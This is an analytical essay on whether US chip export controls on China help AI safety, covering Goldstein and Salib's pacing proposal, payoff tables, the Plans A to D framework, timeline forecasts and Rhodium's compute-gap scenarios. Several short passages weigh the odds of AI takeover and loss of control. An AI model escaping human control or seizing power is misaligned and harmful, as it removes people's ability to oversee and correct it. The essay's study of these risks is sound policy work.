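Some people would keep the chip controls mainly so that the United States can win concessions from China in exchange for lifting them later or not tightening them. They often compare this to arms control, where countries scrap weapons as part of a treaty, and a country that scraps them beforehand has nothing left to offer.

Many supporters of the controls dislike this idea. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, said that strong controls "should not be up for negotiation". Amodei also opposes negotiating over them.

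The second Trump administration has been willing to trade the controls, but mostly for money. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, recounts that in August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. The money came from two American companies, so Beijing conceded nothing. When Trump approved H200 sales that December, The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argued that the United States was again getting little in return.

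### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

In October 2026, the law professor Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed that the United States seek a safety agreement that binds both it and China, and be ready to restrict trade to get one. They expect China to refuse to stay permanently behind. Their proposal came just after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower AI development.

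In an earlier essay, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) wrote that second place is so hard to accept because the winner of an AI race might gain unassailable military dominance, and a war could then mean annihilation for the loser. By agreeing to a pacing deal that froze the current gap, China would voluntarily accept second place.

They also thought the two countries could not give up advanced AI the way the United States and Russia agreed to limit nuclear launchers. A country that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals. But the AI systems that would be useful in war would also cure diseases and create wealth, so a country that gave them up would lose far more. Pacing should be easier to accept, because it only delays those benefits.

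In 2025 their solution was a joint laboratory that would merge, for example, OpenAI and DeepSeek. It would stay ahead of every other developer, so neither country would need to fear a better model built in secret. The two governments would also split the compute used to run models roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies. This would be a big concession for the United States. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* puts the American compute advantage at about sixfold before any further tightening of controls. If the same ratio held for the compute used to run models, an equal split of the existing total would require the United States to give up over 40% of its share and would give China three and a half times what it has.

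The 2026 proposal adds pressure by throttling trade, which means reducing it by degrees rather than stopping it with an embargo. Washington already has a way to do this with chips, because BIS could raise or lower the cap that its January 2026 rule put on shipments to China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested something similar when Trump approved H200 sales, arguing that they would disrupt the AI race much less if Washington limited the number of chips and used each shipment as leverage.

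In a mutual deal, China would limit how fast its developers advance and let others verify compliance. The United States would put the same limits on its own companies and let China keep buying chips. Both American concessions are necessary because, if Washington eased the chip rules but didn't limit its own labs, China would still be in second place.

Gradual cuts should also make the threat more believable, because Washington could start with a cut that costs American companies little. It could then restore supplies in stages as China met its commitments, so neither government would have to make all its concessions before the other made any.

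### How a compute gap changes China's choice

Suppose Chinese leaders value winning a race to very capable AI at 10, losing it at 0, and a deal that paces both countries equally at 4. They think they have a 50% chance of winning if the compute gap is small and a 20% chance if it is large. Racing is then worth 5 to them with a small gap and 2 with a large one, compared with 4 for the deal.

**Illustrative payoffs to China**

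| China's choice | Small compute gap | Large compute gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 5 | 2 |
| Agree to mutual pacing | 4 | 4 |

China races if the gap is small and accepts a deal if the gap is large. With these numbers, a deal is better for China whenever its chance of winning the race is below 40%. But a deal that fixed China in second place would be worth no more to China than losing, so it would race even with a 20% chance of winning. Washington therefore needs to offer equal terms as well as keep the gap large.

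Fear of losing control of AI also makes a deal more attractive. If Chinese leaders thought a race had a one-in-five chance of ending with AI that nobody controls, and valued that outcome at 0, racing with a small gap would be worth 4, the same as the deal. Pressure from chip controls therefore matters most if they are not very worried about losing control.

alesziegler, the forum user who wanted the controls eased, accepts that bargaining needs leverage. But he thinks the United States has plenty of it without the controls, because of its global power, while trust is scarce. In the table, however, general American power helps only if Washington would actually use it against China over AI. The controls are already in force.

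China also has options besides racing and agreeing. Goldstein and Salib, like Katzke and Futerman, warned in 2025 that the country falling behind might attack the leader. Throttling would make an attack more likely if Beijing came to think it couldn't win the race and didn't trust the deal on offer. This is a reason to offer the deal before making the threat.

### What China has to believe

The result reverses if Chinese leaders expect the gap to close by itself. Suppose a race is worth 2 to them if it ends before China's chip factories catch up, and 5 if it ends afterwards. Let *q* be the chance that it ends before they catch up. Racing is then worth 2*q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 3*q*, and China should agree only if *q* is above one in three. If Beijing thinks very capable AI is 15 years away, it should decline and build factories. Outsiders can't determine whether the gap will close in time,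 since even with strict enforcement Rhodium's estimate of the American advantage in 2030 ranges from fivefold to seventeenfold, depending on Chinese chip production.

The same calculation applies if Beijing expects Washington to ease the controls without a deal, and it has had reason to expect this. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 the administration was declining to respond to Chinese cyberespionage with new export controls, for fear of upsetting a trade truce. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, says China's limits on rare-earth exports had "spooked" Washington into a détente. So far, China seems to have used its own trade restrictions quite effectively.

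The evidence from November 2026 points the other way. According to Rhodium Group, BIS issued its rule on remote access, its biggest tightening of Trump's second term, only days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The following week, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist. So Washington will sometimes tighten the controls at an awkward diplomatic moment. It is less clear whether it would do so for the sake of AI safety, because the scandal at Nvidia had just made inaction embarrassing. Rhodium still thinks a muddled path is most likely, partly because American officials fear retaliation.

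Beijing must also believe that Washington would keep its side of a deal. If China slowed down and the controls stayed, China would remain in second place, which is worth 0. If *r* is the chance that Washington lifts the controls, the deal is worth 4*r*, and with a large gap China should accept only if *r* is above one half. That much confidence is hard to expect after Washington's reversal on the H20, and the next president could also restore the controls.

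Americans have a similar worry about China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates Beijing's willingness to make and keep strong AI safety commitments as low. Beijing has made at least one small commitment. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, and China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) starts its case for cooperation from that agreement. But China gave up very little by agreeing to this, compared with what it would give up by slowing its best AI companies.

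If China might break an agreement, rented compute is safer for Washington to trade than chips, because a cloud company can cut off a customer the same day, while nobody can take back a chip after selling it. In one of Rhodium's scenarios, Chinese companies rent American compute through the largest US cloud providers. That would be a real concession, since the American advantage in this scenario falls from a peak of sevenfold in 2027 to between threefold and fivefold by 2030.

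### Whether chips are worth much to Beijing

The National Interest piece said that China did not even want the chips Trump was offering, and the H200s that later piled up in Hong Kong seem to confirm this. A government that keeps its companies from buying H200s won't slow its AI industry to get more of them. It might value newer chips, chipmaking tools or rented compute more. It might also care more about losing supplies its companies already depend on than about gaining new ones, in which case Goldstein and Salib's threat would work better than a simple offer to sell.

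*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, makes the broader objection that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. It gives three reasons. Smugglers get around the controls through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers can improve models with better algorithms instead of more compute, as DeepSeek did. And a country can gain a lot from AI by spreading smaller models through its economy, which doesn't require the most advanced chips.

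The point about smuggling is the strongest of the three. China won't concede much for chips it can get anyway, so enforcement lets Washington ask for more in return. The argument based on DeepSeek is weaker because, as Amodei pointed out in 2025, cheaper training does not reduce a company's demand for chips. The third reason matters for economic competition, but it matters less for a bargain over AI safety, which is mostly about the largest models, and those still need enormous amounts of compute.

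Chatham House also accuses both the Biden and Trump administrations of treating advanced chips as a prize to withhold or bargain with, without thinking about where AI is heading. It would prefer that the United States and its allies use several layers of control: limits on training compute, rules about who can run what on powerful models, and checks on who reaches them through the cloud. But China might also want access to American models and clouds, in which case these layers would give Washington more to trade.

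If chips are losing value as leverage, as Chatham House suggests, that is a reason to negotiate soon. Supporters of permanent controls can wait to see how well the controls work, but anyone who wants to trade the controls away has to do it while China still needs the chips.

### Permanent or for sale

The hardest problem for this view is that offering to trade the controls away makes them harder to maintain. Beijing gains nothing by making concessions unless Washington is willing to end the controls, but that willingness gives those who lose business because of them less reason to keep accepting the losses. According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the possibility of a trade weakens allies' incentives to cooperate and encourages companies to keep up their Chinese business in the hope of future easing. The Dutch government, for example, might question why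 ASML should give up Chinese sales for a policy that Washington could bargain away next year.

The US government could reduce the problem by deciding in advance which controls it would trade. AI chips become outdated within a few years, while a chipmaking tool can add to China's capacity for much longer. So the US could keep the controls on tools permanently and bargain with access to chips and rented compute. Allies that restrict their own toolmakers would then know that the US didn't plan to trade away the tool controls. But Beijing could reasonably expect a permanent ban on tools to keep China in second place, unless the deal also guaranteed it a large and steady supply of compute.

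Thorbecke thinks the two governments should keep AI safety out of their economic bargaining and use their AI talks only to understand which risks each fears and how each is managing them. Offering concessions in exchange for safety does create a bad incentive, since Beijing might hold back precautions that it would otherwise have taken anyway. The answer may be to offer concessions only for steps that require a large sacrifice, such as pacing. They aren't needed for measures that are easy to adopt and help both countries, like the incident-reporting hotline that the White House has moved to set up with China.

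### Stating the terms

This view implies that Washington should keep the controls but say publicly what China would have to do to get them eased. It might offer more rented compute if Chinese developers let outside inspectors examine their largest training runs, and more chips if they kept to an agreed limit on the pace of development. It would also say what happens if China breaks the terms. At present, a Chinese official who wanted to argue for slowing down couldn't tell colleagues what the country would get for it.

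Such terms would be more credible in a law than as a president's promise. The bill in Congress that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips could allow the ban to end early if China joined a pacing agreement that inspectors could verify. The president could then no longer approve sales in return for a share of the revenue, so Beijing would have less reason to wait for easier terms and more reason to believe that Washington would lift the ban as promised.

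But the US government can't promise mutual pacing until it can hold American developers to it. Without that, it can only offer China more chips while China remains behind the US, and Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse that offer.

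## Which assumptions each case needs

People who disagree about chip controls are often imagining different futures. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, sorts these futures by the amount of political will to make AI safe, from Plan A, with the most, to Plan D, with almost none. Someone who expects Plan B and someone who hopes for Plan A can agree on every fact about chips and still want opposite policies.

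### Plans A to D

Marsh describes the four plans in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*.

- **Plan A** is an international agreement, mainly between the United States and China, to slow AI down. Each country has to be able to check that the other isn't training more advanced models than the agreement allows.
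- **Plan B** has no strong agreement, but the US government takes the danger seriously. It builds a lead of at least a year and then spends that lead on safety research, much of which AI systems would do. It works with AI projects that cooperate and sabotages those that don't, including Chinese ones.
- **Plan C** leaves matters mostly to the companies. The leading one is somewhat worried about losing control of AI, and it tries to get far enough ahead to afford a delay.
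- **Plan D** is a race between companies in which the leader isn't worried, and safety depends on a handful of its employees.

Marsh considers Plan A by far the safest of the four plans, with a takeover by AI or by a small group of people roughly half as likely as under Plan B. But he also considers it the least likely to happen, and C or D the most likely. Greenblatt later co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its team puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) podcast interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo. Marsh's nickname for Plan B was "burn the lead", but *AI 2040* uses that name for Plan C and calls Plan B "Fight China", according to the list in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

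Chip controls matter most in Plan B, which can't work without a long lead. Marsh calls them "likely useful for Plan B worlds under short timelines". But a lead doesn't determine how the race ends, and Marsh sees only four possible endings. The United States could impose its will on China, or hand control to AI systems that it may not be able to trust. China could anticipate either outcome and escalate, perhaps to war. Or the two countries could still make a deal, but years of hostile chip production would have made it harder to verify.

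In Plan C the controls may not help at all. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company in this position. They assume that the company leads its competitors, American or foreign, by 1 to 12 months. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese one. Controls that add a year to the Chinese gap give the company no extra time, because the American rival still catches up after six months. The extra year is useful only if the government also restrains the American rival, which is roughly what Amodei wants. Even for a well-run Plan C, the roadmap considers an AI takeover arguably the most likely result.

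In Plan D, nobody with authority would use the extra time. The controls could still keep some people from getting dangerous models, but they wouldn't make the leading company more careful.

Plan A is where people disagree about whether the controls help or hurt. Marsh thinks they encourage smuggling, which would make an agreement harder to check because China could have uncounted chips. But the controls also give Washington leverage, and he thinks the net effect depends on which government is reluctant. If Washington wants a deal and Beijing is reluctant, the controls pressure Beijing to negotiate. If Beijing wants a deal and Washington doesn't, the controls make a deal less likely by making racing look safer to Washington.

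Staff at the AI Futures Project disagree about the controls. Marsh would prefer to let China buy chips with built-in verification mechanisms, which would give manufacturers a reason to develop these mechanisms.

### What each case takes for granted

The three cases for and against the controls depend on five factual questions. The table shows the answer that each case needs.

| Question | Controls buy time | Controls make AI more dangerous | Controls are for trading |
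|---|---|---|---|
| Will very capable AI arrive before China can make enough good chips? | Yes | Not soon, for the argument about lost influence | Yes, and Beijing must expect it |
| Is China racing toward very capable AI? | It is at least close enough to put pressure on Americans | Not yet, but controls could provoke it | It would race if it thought it could win |
| Does a lead survive copying and theft? | Mostly | Either answer, but "no" helps | Yes, or Beijing has little to fear |
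| Would Americans use a lead to slow down? | Yes | Either answer, but "no" helps | Only as their side of a deal |
| Could the two countries reach a deal and check it? | Either answer | Yes, if Washington eases the controls (for the argument about trust) | Yes, if Washington keeps the controls until China agrees |

People who want to ease the controls to build trust and people who want to trade them away both assume that a deal is possible. They disagree only about whether the controls make one more likely. Someone who thinks a deal is hopeless should reject both arguments and ask whether Americans would use a lead well.

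A single fact can also weaken some of the cases and strengthen another. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, the controls probably gain less time, because China would trail anyway. Washington would also need less leverage, because Beijing would give up less by agreeing not to build AGI. But the danger of provoking a race would be greater, because no race would already be under way.

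Timing matters to nearly every case. The Brookings article that favoured looser controls argued that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being imminent. The case for trading controls away depends on that assumption just as much.

### An illustrative sum

A rough calculation shows how the answers combine. The formula and the numbers are the author's own and purely illustrative.

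**Time gained for safety = months of lead added by controls × chance that critical systems arrive while the gap is open × share of the lead that survives copying and theft × share spent on safety**

"Critical systems" here means AI capable enough that losing control of it could be catastrophic, and the "gap" is the American advantage in compute.

Suppose the controls add 12 months to the lead. There is a 60% chance that critical systems arrive while the gap is open, half of the lead survives copying and theft, and Americans spend a quarter of what is left on safety. The gain is

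12 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.9 months.

This is an average. There is a 60% chance of gaining a month and a half and a 40% chance of gaining nothing.

The twelve months of added lead shrink to a gain of less than a month, even though none of the other numbers is especially pessimistic. Because the factors multiply, a single factor near zero removes almost the whole benefit, however good the others are. If Americans spent only 5% of the lead on safety, the gain would fall to 0.18 months, or about five days. Doubling the added lead to 24 months would raise it only to 0.36 months, and getting back to 0.9 would require the controls to add five years. So a supporter of the controls who thinks American companies would spend very little of a lead on safety should probably try to change that before working on tighter chip rules.

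The controls might also change the chance of a verified agreement. Suppose such an agreement would buy 24 months for safety. Then

**net effect = time gained from the lead − 24 months × fall in the chance of an agreement.**

The two terms cancel when the chance of an agreement falls by 0.9 ÷ 24, or 3.75 percentage points. If the controls cut that chance from 20% to 16%, they do slightly more harm than good. If Americans would spend only 5% of the lead on safety, a fall of 0.75 points is enough to cancel the gain.

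The less likely an agreement was to begin with, the larger the share of its chances the controls would have to destroy to cancel the 0.9 months gained from the lead. That share is a little under a fifth if the chance of an agreement was 20%, the top of the *AI 2040* team's range, and three quarters if it was 5%, the bottom. If the chance was below 3.75%, the lead would outweigh this kind of harm even if the controls ruled out an agreement completely. This explains much of the disagreement between people who think a deal is unlikely and people who think it is the main hope.

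The break-even fall also depends on how long the agreement lasts. The slowdown in *AI 2040* lasts ten years, not two. If a deal bought the full 120 months, the break-even fall would be only 0.75 points, even with a quarter of the lead spent on safety. But in a comment under Zvi's post, someone from the *AI 2040* side gave the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously degrading before the end. At those odds, if a broken deal lasted five years on average, the expected gain would be 90 months and the break-even fall would be one point.

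If the controls make an agreement more likely, the second term becomes a gain. Raising the chance by five percentage points would add 1.2 months, for a total of 2.1, so more than half of the benefit would come from bargaining. Someone could therefore support the controls while expecting American companies to waste any lead, but they would still have to believe that Washington would make those companies keep to a deal.

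### Where the sum misleads

The sum treats every month as equally valuable, which may be badly wrong. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that making superintelligence safe will probably take more than a year. He expects developers to have to stop several times, and perhaps redo some training with a different design. If he's right, an extra month that still leaves developers well short of the time they need may achieve very little, while a long agreement could determine whether they succeed. An even smaller fall in the chance of a deal would then be enough for the controls to do net harm. But if researchers mostly need a few weeks to run tests they already know how to run, the first month is worth much more than the twentieth, and the comparison shifts toward the controls.

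The factors also affect each other. Anthropic expects companies and governments to neglect safety when the race is close, so a longer lead may raise the share of it they spend on safety. Suppose the American lead is 6 months without controls and 18 months with them, and the share spent on safety rises from 10% to 25%. Ignoring timing and theft, the time spent on safety rises from 0.6 months to 4.5, a gain of 3.9. The formula gives only 3, because it counts 25% of the 12 added months but leaves out the extra safety work done in the original 6.

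Better security against model theft would preserve more of the lead, but it might also encourage companies to speed up. Marsh points out that companies have less incentive to push ahead if they expect thieves to take their models quickly.

Chip controls could add a lot of time even when China can easily copy the American lead, a case in which the formula gives almost none. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a situation in which Chinese developers advance mainly by using leaked American models and methods. When American companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy, so they slow down too. The American companies can therefore go as slowly as China would on its own without losing their position. Chip controls should make that pace slower, but the extra time depends on something holding all the American companies to it.

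The calculation leaves out any haste that the controls cause by worsening the rivalry. If that haste eliminated more than 0.9 months of safety work, the controls would do net harm in the example even if no agreement had ever been possible.

The formula also leaves out any difference in how safely the two countries would build AI. If American developers are much more careful than Chinese ones, it is safer for them to build advanced AI first, even if they spend none of their lead on slowing down. One of Marsh's reasons for favouring the controls is broader: the United States seems more likely to use the power of advanced AI wisely. Someone confident of that could support the controls even if the formula gave zero.

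## When very capable AI arrives and when China's own chips catch up

The arrival date of very capable AI matters to the argument over chip controls only relative to when China can make enough good chips for itself. If very capable AI arrives in 2028, Chinese developers will have to compete using chips they have bought, rented or smuggled, plus whatever Huawei can produce. If it arrives in 2045, China will have had almost two decades to build chip factories.

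For this reason, ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from a law and economics think tank, treats timelines as the fundamental question in the debate. Wessner's *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (2026) concludes that controls can delay China's progress but can't secure lasting American leadership. A delay may be enough for AI safety if it covers the dangerous period.

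China also has to keep up with rising demand for chips. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips, and by 2030 a leading model might need millions. So Huawei could multiply its output several times and still fall further behind what a leading model requires.

### Forecasts of when it arrives

Some of the earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

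Their main evidence was a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive forecast in their group put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

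METR's estimate is quite uncertain, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Its main measure, an index of benchmark scores, gives 1.9 for Anthropic's models but only 1.4 when METR counts models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

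Lifland and colleagues used several methods to get from this kind of evidence to a date.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI has taken over | Late 2027 |
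| Extend the growing benefit to research from each gain in model ability | July or December 2027 |
| Apply a simple model of self-improvement by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

The results all fall within about a year and a half of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of the methods rely on what happened at one company over the past year, so if that year was unusual, they could all be wrong for the same reason.

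The group's record is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In 2025 members of the group moved their dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier (*A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, 2026). In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. Three months later, even Kokotajlo's forecast moved about a year earlier, largely because of one report, and another report could move it back.

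Two founders of Google DeepMind also expect AGI fairly soon, though they define it differently. Shane Legg defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do the mental work most people typically do. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reported that he gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He expected full AGI to follow three to six years after minimal AGI, and to also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories.

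Demis Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In an October 2026 interview he said he expected it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In June he had said three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's report on the interview, *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). His AGI sounds much like Legg's full AGI, which Legg's timetable put in the early 2030s, so the two founders seem to differ by a few years on when the same thing will arrive.

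*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports much later dates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Between April 20 and May 11, the panel forecast when most of its members would agree that a commercial AI system could beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

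These forecasts differ partly because they measure different things. AI could surpass people at AI research years before an affordable product beat top professionals in every desk job, and the panel might need more time to agree that it had. The panel's dates also allow for regulation, war or anything else that might slow AI down, while Lifland and colleagues do not account for a deliberate slowdown.

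But there is disagreement about pace, and the panel's forecasts have held up poorly. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached that success rate on tasks that take three hours and six minutes.

For chip controls, the important milestone is the first AI that could cause a catastrophe if people lost control of it. An automated AI researcher would plausibly qualify long before AI could outperform the best accountants at a reasonable price. The AI Futures Project's forecast is therefore more relevant than the panel's, even for someone who thinks it is a few years too early.

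The time the controls might gain depends heavily on which forecast is used for the chance that critical systems arrive while the gap is open. If China needs until 2039 to catch up in chips, which is within the 10 to 15 years that Amodei suggested in 2025, the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance (80% × 25%) that its version of AGI arrives by then. With the other inputs unchanged from the illustrative sum that gave 0.9 months, the average gain is 12 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.3 months, or about nine days. Someone who trusts the AI Futures Project might put the chance at 90%, which gives 1.35 months.

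### Rhodium's scenarios for the compute gap

How long the American advantage in compute lasts depends on US policy and Chinese chip manufacturing. Rhodium Group published scenarios on December 2, 2026, that compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms.

In Rhodium's enforcement scenario, Washington stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. In the transactional scenario, it makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through the largest US cloud companies. Rhodium then considers what happens if China's chip production grows slowly or quickly.

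**US compute as a multiple of the compute available to Chinese firms**

| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |

Without strict enforcement, the gap in 2027 would be about six- or sevenfold, so enforcement roughly doubles it. By 2030, China's factories matter at least as much as American policy. The gap is fivefold if Washington enforces the controls strictly and Chinese chipmakers do well, and the same if Washington makes deals and Chinese chipmakers do badly.

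On Rhodium's figures, Chinese chips would not make the controls nearly irrelevant until after 2030, even if Chinese output grows rapidly. If American compute is the same under both policies, enforcement in 2027 leaves Chinese firms with about 8% as much compute as the United States has, instead of 14%. In 2030, with rapid growth in Chinese output, they have 20% instead of 33%. In both years, enforcement removes roughly 40% of the compute they would otherwise have.

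Both scenarios assume that Washington stops the smuggling and unregulated renting of chips, which it has not yet done. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, that is about a million chips.

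Part of the evidence from Nanos and colleagues is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. China counts imports by where they were made, while Taiwan counts exports by where it shipped them, so the difference is largely servers that passed through other countries. Many are ordinary, unrestricted servers, but the ones moving through Indonesia and Malaysia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues also point out that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

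If enforcement stays patchy, the gap in 2027 could therefore be smaller than in either scenario.

### What China's factories can make

China's advanced chip production depends mainly on SMIC, which makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips. SMIC can make 7-nanometre chips, but if it goes further without the best machines, its yield (the share of chips that work) will fall sharply. TSMC and Samsung are already shifting most of their advanced capacity to 2 nanometres.

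Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) estimates that China could make about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if yields are poor and a quarter of its 7-nanometre capacity goes to AI chips. If half of the chips work and half of the capacity goes to AI, it could make more than 6 million. Doubling the share of capacity only doubles output, so the low estimate implies a yield of about 20%. Most of the remaining capacity makes processors for Huawei's phones, so China could produce more AI chips fairly quickly by making fewer phones.

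Six million chips would roughly equal the number of Blackwell chips that Nvidia shipped in the year to the third quarter of 2025. But the Chinese ones are much weaker. David Feith, in an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. At that ratio, 6 million Ascends would do the work of 750,000 to 1.2 million of Nvidia's best. Feith thinks the ratio could reach 17 by 2027, which would bring the equivalent down to about 350,000. (His 17 compares single chips, whereas Rhodium's compares total compute.)

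AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, have about 85% of the market, and America's Micron has the rest. US controls ban sales of this memory to China. Once Huawei uses up its stockpile, it can finish only as many chips as Chinese companies can supply memory for. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) aims to mass-produce a version called HBM3 in 2026, but Rhodium considers its ability to do so unproven. CXMT has done well with ordinary memory, though it is two to three years behind the leaders there, and its share of world capacity has risen from 10% to over 16% since 2024.

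Chinese factories also depend on foreign toolmakers, which have about 75% of the Chinese market. But over seven quarters from mid-2024, the five leading foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell by about 3% a year, while the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by 36% a year. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, makes almost every kind of chipmaking tool except the lithography machines that print circuits.

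Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would push the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing restricted machines already in Chinese factories. Without servicing and spare parts, the machines would eventually fail. Beijing could retaliate by withholding tungsten, magnets and other materials that toolmakers need.

China has plenty of electricity. Rhodium estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres running American hardware, more than twice the US figure. Huawei's flagship system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same work, so on Huawei hardware that electricity would do the work of about 110 gigawatts on Nvidia's. That would still be enough to match total American compute in 2030, if China had the chips.

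New chip factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and needed almost five years to start volume production. Chinese builders may be faster, but most of the AI chips China makes before 2030 will come from factories it already has or has begun building. So if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 or 2028, or even a couple of years later, China will probably still be short of compute.

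### Whether self-improvement is decisive or gradual

Early arrival of very capable AI favours the controls most if a lead of a few years has lasting effects. Rhodium sees the main dispute as whether full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human help, would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe the United States has a short window in which its compute advantage matters enormously. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and his allies consider self-improvement another step in the normal development of AI.

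If Anthropic is right, a chip shortage in 2027 and 2028 could determine which country has the most powerful AI and how much care goes into building it, and China's chip output in 2035 would hardly matter. If Huang is right, a country that falls a year behind gets similar systems a year later, and the controls have to work for far longer to have much effect.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how fast self-improvement might happen. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic. A model's ability depends on methods as well as training compute. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

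If labour and the compute for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour × compute. With compute unchanged, finding better methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster discovery also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. The company's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve. If better models keep speeding up research further, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

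Her model also implies that a compute gap matters more once AI does the research. Suppose two countries have equally good researchers and AI models, but one has 12 times as much compute. While people do the research, that country finds better methods about 3.5 times as fast (√12). Once AI does the research, compute provides the labour as well as the experiments, so that country finds better methods 12 times as fast (√(12 × 12)). With a fivefold compute gap, the advantage rises from about 2.2 times to 5 times.

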